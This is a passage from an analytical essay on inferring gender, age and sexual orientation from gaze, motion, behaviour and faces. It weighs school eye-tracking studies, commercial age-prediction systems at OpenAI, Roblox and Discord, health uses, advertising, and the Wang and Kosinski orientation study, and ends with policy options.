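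Other studies disagree about how much demographics matter. *Machine Learning Grade Prediction Using Students' Grades and Demographics* (2026) reports that variables such as parental education meaningfully improve predictions based on academic records. *A novel association and ranking approach identifies factors affecting educational outcomes* (2025) found that the usual demographic factors were not strongly associated with graduation among science and engineering students at either of two institutions. The importance of demographics may well depend on the students and on what other data is available.

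None of these studies used gender guessed from gaze, which should be even less helpful. Software calculates the guess from the recording, so it adds no information about the pupil for a program that already has the recording. At most, the guess might be a convenient summary of the recording for a model trained on very few pupils.

### Balancing training data by behaviour

A school may still want its early-warning model to work equally well for girls and boys. Cock, Bilal and colleagues (2023), in *Protected Attributes Tell Us Who, Behavior Tells Us How*, tried to achieve this without giving the model demographic data. They reasoned that a model learns common ways of studying better than rare ones, and so makes more mistakes about students who study in unusual ways. They grouped students by behaviour and oversampled the smaller groups, repeating their examples in the training data.

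The researchers tested it on 264 middle-school pupils playing a science game and 191 university students taking linear algebra. In the game, pupils predicted which team would win a tug-of-war. Some ran systematic experiments first, while others relied on trial and error. The researchers sorted the pupils into six groups according to such habits. They sorted the university students into five groups, based on factors such as how regularly the students worked.

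The original models missed many students who needed help. In the game, they missed 70% of struggling boys and 53% of struggling girls, although the data included almost equal numbers of boys and girls. In the algebra course, they missed 56% of struggling women and 43% of struggling men. The table shows how these gaps changed, in percentage points.

| Gap in the share of struggling students missed | Original | Balanced by behaviour | Balanced by combined demographics |
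|---|---|---|---|
| Game: girls and boys | 17 | 9 | 8 |
| Game: two schools | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| Algebra: women and men | 13 | 1 | 2 |
| Algebra: two groups by country of diploma | 16 | 9 | 2 |

Balancing by behaviour reduced the gender gaps about as much as balancing by demographics, but it was less effective at reducing the gaps between schools and countries. It did not significantly reduce overall accuracy in the game. In the algebra course, accuracy rose, but the gap in false alarms between women and men grew.

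These results call for caution because the numbers are small. If women failed algebra at the same rate as everyone else, only about 28 of them failed, so a gap of 13 points amounts to about four women. The researchers also tried several ways of oversampling and chose the one with the smallest demographic gaps. That choice still required students' demographic data, and the gaps could be larger for new students.

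Cock and colleagues acknowledge that a school without such data can't confirm that the method worked. Asking a sample of pupils their gender, and using the answers only to check the method, would be closer to what Baker and colleagues recommend than guessing every pupil's gender.

### Can pupils refuse?

The pupils in the virtual-classroom study were volunteers. They and their legal guardians gave informed consent, and an ethics board approved the research. The paper doesn't say whether the consent forms mentioned predicting gender.

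Pupils have less freedom in an ordinary lesson. They have to attend, the teacher marks their work, and refusing a headset might mean missing the lesson or standing out in front of friends. The Swedish regulator rejected families' consent to face recognition for similar reasons. Pupils could realistically refuse only if the school offered an equally good lesson without eye tracking. The school should also ask the pupils as well as their parents.

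Families may also not know what they are agreeing to. Privacy International's *From Playground to Database* (2025) describes how schools in England combine records of attendance, test results, behaviour, health and safeguarding. Schools increasingly store these records in commercial systems, and the data can pass to local authorities, social services and companies, often without families noticing. The national database has kept pupils' named records indefinitely since 2002. If a school added a gender guess to a pupil's file, the pupil might never find out.

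Privacy International reports that some English schools were advised that they could guess a child's ethnicity if a parent had not provided it. This involved no eye tracking or machine learning, but it shows how an institution's wish for complete records can override a parent's decision not to disclose information.

Outside review can make up for some of this imbalance. In *Automated Visual Attention Detection using Mobile Eye Tracking in Behavioral Classroom Studies*, Bozkir, Kosel and colleagues (2025) had four mathematics teachers wear eye-tracking glasses in classes with 69 pupils in total. Face recognition software then identified which pupil the teacher was looking at, and was right about 90% of the time in the best case. Bavaria's education ministry reviewed the study's data protection, ethics and necessity. Such a review seems a sensible minimum when a device records children who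 aren't wearing it.

### What eye-tracking researchers say about their own ethics

In *REFLECTing SPERET* (2025), Hindennach, Elfares and colleagues asked 20 eye-tracking researchers to write about the ethics of their own projects. The participants' main concern was privacy. One, who was developing a learning environment that assesses students, worried that teachers could discover things they wouldn't normally see, and wanted only the student to be able to replay a session. Another feared that eye tracking could be misused "to police children who are chronically disengaged".

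The participants paid less attention to whether their results applied to people outside their studies. Many assumed so, and one admitted that the volunteers were mostly students the team already knew. Some who did basic research could not think of any way to misuse it. That view is too relaxed for work on gender and gaze, because a company may need only a published method to start building a product.

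The sample was small, with 20 participants, eight of them master's students. All had come to workshops on privacy and ethics, so they may have been more concerned about these issues than their colleagues. In a separate survey of 20 eye-tracking researchers, the average score for ethical reflection was 4.82 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. The field's main conference introduced a privacy and ethics statement in 2024, but Hindennach and colleagues note that its effect on researchers' ethical reasoning has not been studied.

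## Should such models be built or used outside education?

A school can ask pupils their gender, because few have a reason to lie. Asking for age works less well, since a 12-year-old who wants to use an app for adults has a reason to enter an earlier year of birth. Age checks are therefore probably the strongest case for inferring a trait, and large companies already run them. The case is weaker in medicine, where age and sex are usually on file, and weaker still in advertising.

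### How companies estimate age from behaviour

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting which ChatGPT users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals used, including how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age. A help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people talk about. The prediction can override a date of birth the user has already given, and it can change later. When the company is unsure, it applies the under-18 settings.

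According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an adult whom the model mistakes for a minor keeps the account but moves to a restricted version that limits sexual and violent content, among other things. To leave this version, the adult sends a live selfie or a government ID to Persona, an outside company that deletes the image within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate and stops running predictions on the account. People can also object by email to the use of their data for age prediction.

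After users of the game platform Roblox have their age estimated from their face, a second system checks their behaviour for signs that somebody else, such as a younger sibling, has taken over the account. Roblox's *Beyond the Selfie* (2026) describes separate models for users' social circles, what and when they play, their account activity, their language, and patterns learned by the platform's recommendation system. Each model gives a probability for every age band, and a final model combines these probabilities.

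The training labels come from nearly 30 million strong age checks, but people who complete such checks differ from those who don't. Roblox corrects for this by giving more weight to users from under-represented groups. If half of all 30-year-olds completed a check but only a tenth of 13-year-olds did, each labelled 30-year-old would count twice and each labelled 13-year-old ten times. This weighting can't correct for differences that nobody measured.

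In September 2026, Discord, a chat service, started using a model to sort its users into adults, teenagers and "unconfirmed". Discord uses signals such as the account's age and the kinds of chat groups a person has joined, and says it doesn't look at messages or calls. Adults it hasn't recognised can confirm their age with a credit card, a selfie or ID, or through an app store. In the UK, Discord doesn't let the model set the age group, and asks people who want adult content to confirm theirs themselves.

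### How often are they wrong?

Neither of OpenAI's descriptions of its age model gives an error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing a Wall Street Journal report, says the system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18 would have been misclassified.

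The article doesn't say how often the model mistakes adults for minors. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are minors and the model catches 88 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 900 adults, 45 adults end up in the teen version, about a third of its users. At 15%, the 135 flagged adults would outnumber the minors there. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults stuck in teen mode, but complaints can't show whether the true rate is closer to 5% or 15%.

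Roblox has published more, although its figures are hard to interpret:

- The model's mean average precision is above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. This measures how well the model ranks accounts by how likely they are to belong in an age band. It isn't the share of accounts that the model puts in the right band.
- More than 99% of its confident estimates stay in the same broad band from one day to the next. A model that was wrong about the same child every day would also pass this test.
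- When the model is confident, it agrees with trained human reviewers about adults more than 80% of the time. The disagreement could be as high as one in five, and some of it may be the reviewers' fault.

Discord says its accuracy matches what is possible with biometrics, but users can't tell from this how often it makes each kind of mistake. It also says that more than 90% of users won't have to confirm their age. That figure measures convenience, not accuracy, because even a system that labelled everyone an adult would let all users skip confirmation.

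Which mistake is worse also depends on the service. In ChatGPT, an adult misclassified as a teenager loses some features. On a platform that uses age to decide who can chat with whom, an adult misclassified as a child might be able to chat with children.

### Is guessing better than asking for ID?

The argument for guessing age from behaviour is that the alternatives are worse. Self-declared age is easy to fake, and checking everyone's documents would create a huge collection of IDs and faces. With a behavioural model, a company can skip that check for most adults by using data it already holds.

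However, people whose age a model misjudges still have to prove it. EFF's *Discord Voluntarily Pushes Mandatory Age Verification Despite Recent Data Breach* (2026), by a digital-rights group, warns that a failed guess leads to a demand for ID or a face scan, and that such data tend to leak. Discord has since added other ways to confirm age, which answers part of this objection. Guessing also requires a company to analyse what people do. Google's *Ensuring a safer online experience for U.S. kids and teens* says its model uses people's searches and the categories of YouTube videos they watch. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *What YouTube's AI "Age Estimator" Gets Wrong* raises concerns about gay teenagers looking for a community and people looking for help with their mental health. The group would prefer safeguards for everyone, such as less autoplay and fewer targeted advertisements.

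That seems right for features that harm adults too. It doesn't help with material that adults may reasonably want and children shouldn't see.

A correct guess is also useful only if the protection it activates works. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. One tester posed as a 13-year-old on an account linked to a parent and talked about self-harm for 15 minutes, but the parent got no alert. Longer conversations of up to an hour on other accounts didn't trigger an alert either.

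### Checking age from a few seconds of motion

Gharib, Cascone and Zizi (2026), in *A-GE*, propose an age check that needs no ID, photograph or browsing history. They work for Aerendir Mobile, the company behind the system. The user holds a phone while its motion sensors record small movements, and a set of decision trees uses these movements to predict whether the user is at least 16. The phone does the calculation and sends only the answer.

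The researchers trained the model on 273 people and tested it on 359 others. Only 73 people in the test group were under 16, so a test with equal numbers of people under 16 and people 16 or over would have 146 people. The published percentages are all consistent with a test of that size.

| Recording | Accuracy | People classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One of 3 seconds | 83.6% | 122 of 146 |
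| One of 5 seconds | 89.0% | 130 of 146 |
| One of 6 seconds | 87.7% | 128 of 146 |
| Two of 3 seconds, averaged | 91.1% | 133 of 146 |
| Two of 4 seconds, averaged (the best result) | 93.8% | 137 of 146 |

The 93.8% in the abstract is probably somewhat too high because it is the best result from many combinations of recording length, number of recordings and sensor speed. The 87.7% for a single six-second recording has a margin of error of about five percentage points.

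The test may also have been easier than a real age check. The participants were between 4 and 69 years old, and telling a six-year-old from a 45-year-old is presumably easier than telling a 15-year-old from a 17-year-old. When Gharib and colleagues tried to predict exact ages from six seconds of motion, the average error was 8.5 years, and only a third of the predictions were within five years. They don't report accuracy for people close to the age limit, where it matters most.

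The model may also be less accurate for women. It correctly classified 29 of 32 adult men but only 24 of 32 adult women, mistaking a quarter of the women for under-16s. The groups are small, so the gap could be due to chance. It could also arise because the model depends partly on something that varies with both sex and age, such as hand size.

The researchers also tried to infer other attributes from the recordings. From the same six seconds, a model guessed gender with 72.6% accuracy and an AUC of 0.807, about as accurate as the virtual-classroom model was with a minute of gaze data. Guesses about handedness were much less accurate, at 55% to 57%.

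Gharib and colleagues reply that the motion data never leave the phone. This is a good safeguard if the developer sticks to it, but website visitors would find it hard to tell whether the site's code was estimating only their age or also their gender. A child could also hand the phone to an older sibling for six seconds. The researchers don't offer A-GE as a replacement for an official age check where the law requires certainty. It might work as one option among several for a low-stakes check.

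### When does a health model need sex or age?

Doctors often need a patient's age and sex to interpret a measurement. A common formula from 2021 uses them to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from the level of creatinine, a waste product. At age 50 and a level of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre, it gives about 92 for a man and 69 for a woman, so labelling a healthy man as female could make his kidneys look impaired.

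This is a reason to keep accurate records rather than guess. In the Apple study, Erturk and colleagues predicted 57 health-related outcomes, from smoking history to sleep quality. Their data came from volunteers who had given informed consent, chosen which data to share and answered surveys. A health app whose users have agreed to all this can also ask for their sex and age.

One possible exception is finding mixed-up files. If a heart recording in a woman's file looks like a man's, a clerk may have attached it to the wrong patient. But if only one in 1,000 recordings came from someone of the other sex, a model with 89% accuracy would raise about 110 false alarms in looking for it, so only a far more accurate model would be worth running.

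Age offers a better exception, because the gap between predicted and actual age can be informative. *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor* (Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2021) reports that patients whose age predicted from an electrocardiogram was more than eight years above their actual age died at about 1.8 times the rate of those with little or no gap. Recorded age can't replace the prediction here, because doctors need both to calculate the gap. There is no obvious equivalent for sex.

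### Advertising and pricing

Companies already target advertisements by age and gender. Meta lets advertisers in its virtual-reality products choose audiences by these traits, as well as by location and use of its other services, according to documentation that Jarin and colleagues cite. A retailer can also infer a sensitive trait from ordinary purchases, as Target did with pregnancy.

One fear is that advertisers will infer such traits from headset sensors. Jarin and colleagues suggest that an advertiser could do this to avoid paying a platform for targeting. They also describe more manipulative uses, such as showing a virtual fall from a building to someone whose movements suggest a fear of heights. These scenarios come from a threat model, and the researchers don't report that any advertiser has done this.

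Fears that companies will set prices by inferred traits also go beyond the evidence. No company appears to have publicly admitted setting prices by a trait guessed from gaze, pulse or movement, though customers would have trouble detecting it. Prices can differ by ethnicity without any inference about individuals. In 2015, the news organisation ProPublica found that the Princeton Review, a test-preparation company, charged different prices for the same online tutoring depending on the customer's postcode. Asian customers were almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price. The company said it had set prices by region, and nothing suggested that it had guessed anyone's ethnicity.

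Advertisers can argue that people prefer relevant advertisements and that a wrong guess does a viewer very little harm. Both points are reasonable for products like shampoo, but much weaker for jobs, loans or housing, where someone who never sees an offer can't accept it. Guessing age can also reduce advertising, since OpenAI shows no advertisements to accounts it places in the teen version. But a company can do that without passing the guess to advertisers.

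### The study of sexual orientation and faces

Some researchers build such models to warn people about them. The most disputed example is *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation from facial images* (2018), by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University.

Wang and Kosinski collected 35,326 photographs of 14,776 white Americans from a dating website and inferred each person's sexual orientation from the gender of the partners they were seeking. An existing face-recognition network converted each photograph into a list of numbers, which a logistic regression used to predict orientation. Given one photograph each of a gay man and a straight man, the model correctly identified the gay man 81% of the time. The equivalent figure for women was 71%. Human judges were correct 61% of the time for men and 54% for women.

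These figures are AUCs. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for other models, they correspond to about 73% and 65% accuracy when the groups are the same size. With five photographs per person, the AUCs rose to 91% and 83%.

Even the higher figures leave many errors in a realistic population. Wang and Kosinski simulated a group of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men the model rated most likely to be gay, 47 were gay, compared with about 7 expected from picking at random, but the other 53 were straight.

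Wang and Kosinski suggested that hormones before birth affect both face shape and sexual orientation. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Alexander Todorov and Margaret Mitchell disagreed in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018). They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that gay and straight people differed on average in make-up, glasses and facial hair. They also argued that camera angle could explain the apparent differences in face shape, because a photograph taken from below makes the jaw look larger. Wang and Kosinski had found that the outline of the face alone carried some information about orientation, but camera angle changes the outline too.

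John Leuner repeated the work in a 2019 master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, *A Replication Study*, using 20,910 new photographs from dating websites.

| Model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 68% | 77% |
| Face shape only | 62% | 72% |
| Heavily blurred photographs | 63% | 72% |

The result held up in Leuner's replication, although this time the model did better on women. Deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair and head angle didn't alter its predictions, and head angle was unrelated to orientation, which counts against part of the criticism. However, blurred photographs, which keep a face's brightness and colours but lose most of its detail, predicted orientation as well as face shape did. Leuner concluded that dating photographs carry information about orientation, but that the share due to anatomy remains unknown. The biological explanation is therefore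 unproven, but posting such photographs still puts people's privacy at risk.

### Was it right to publish?

The American advocacy groups GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign called the study dangerous and flawed, partly because it left out people of colour and bisexual people. Wang and Kosinski replied that they had hesitated to publish. They said they had only shown what widely used methods could already do, not invented a tool, and that people and lawmakers needed to know.

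They have a good point about the tool. The face network was public and logistic regression is a standard method, so a government with labelled photographs could have built the model without them. Withholding the paper would have done little to protect people.

The model's apparent legitimacy is a more serious problem. Police in a country that punishes homosexuality can do harm with an inaccurate model if it seems scientific. A man whom it wrongly flags can't easily prove that he is straight. The biological explanation made this worse by suggesting that the model had detected something fixed in the face, and the warning didn't depend on that explanation.

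A warning is most useful to those who can act on it. People can't easily change their faces, so the main audience is lawmakers. The EU has since banned this kind of inference, though crediting one paper with the ban would be an exaggeration. Publishing the finding still seems defensible if the 47-in-100 result is as prominent as the 81% and the hormone theory is left out. Researchers can often make the same point with a less dangerous trait, such as height or controller grip in Nair and colleagues' sabre game.

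### Four policies

The strictest policy is not to build such models. Keyes's critique of automatic gender recognition supports this policy, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project takes a similar view of age estimation on YouTube. It is the safest policy for models that infer sexual orientation, because a good use for them is hard to imagine. A ban on all such models would also rule out the research on heart age, and websites would have to check users' ages with documents or apply the same restrictions to everyone.

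Another option is to build models but not release them. Microsoft did something close to this in 2022, when it announced that it would remove gender and age estimates from its public face-analysis service but still allow some use in an app for blind people. Withholding a model stops casual misuse, but it doesn't stop companies from building their own, as OpenAI, Roblox and Discord did.

Nair and colleagues' warning and Bozkir and colleagues' proposal for separate permissions suggest that some researchers would allow such models only with consent. A stricter rule would also require proof of benefit. Requiring consent suits health apps but works poorly for age checks, because the children a service is looking for are the most likely to refuse.

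The EU's AI Act mostly regulates uses, so it can allow a technique for one purpose and ban it for another. Such rules are hard to enforce because users cannot see what a company infers on its own servers.

| Policy | Age checks | Health | Advertising | Research as a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not build | documents, or the same safeguards for everyone | recorded sex and age only | no inferred traits | tests of existing products only |
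| Build but do not release | in-house systems continue | in-house systems continue | in-house systems continue | findings published, model withheld |
| Consent and proven benefit | one option among several | allowed if patients agree and gain | only for people who opt in | only with volunteers, not photographs taken from a website |
| Regulate uses | allowed with safeguards | allowed with safeguards | depends on the trait and the product | allowed, with harmful uses banned |

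Regulating how these models are used seems the best general approach, with an outright ban on inferring traits such as sexual orientation and a consent requirement for health and advertising uses. Age checks need a different condition because consent can't serve as the safeguard there. Before a service relies on a behavioural age model, it should publish how often the model mistakes minors for adults and adults for minors, with separate figures for people within a year or two of the age limit. It should also offer at least one way to appeal that requires neither a face scan nor an ID.
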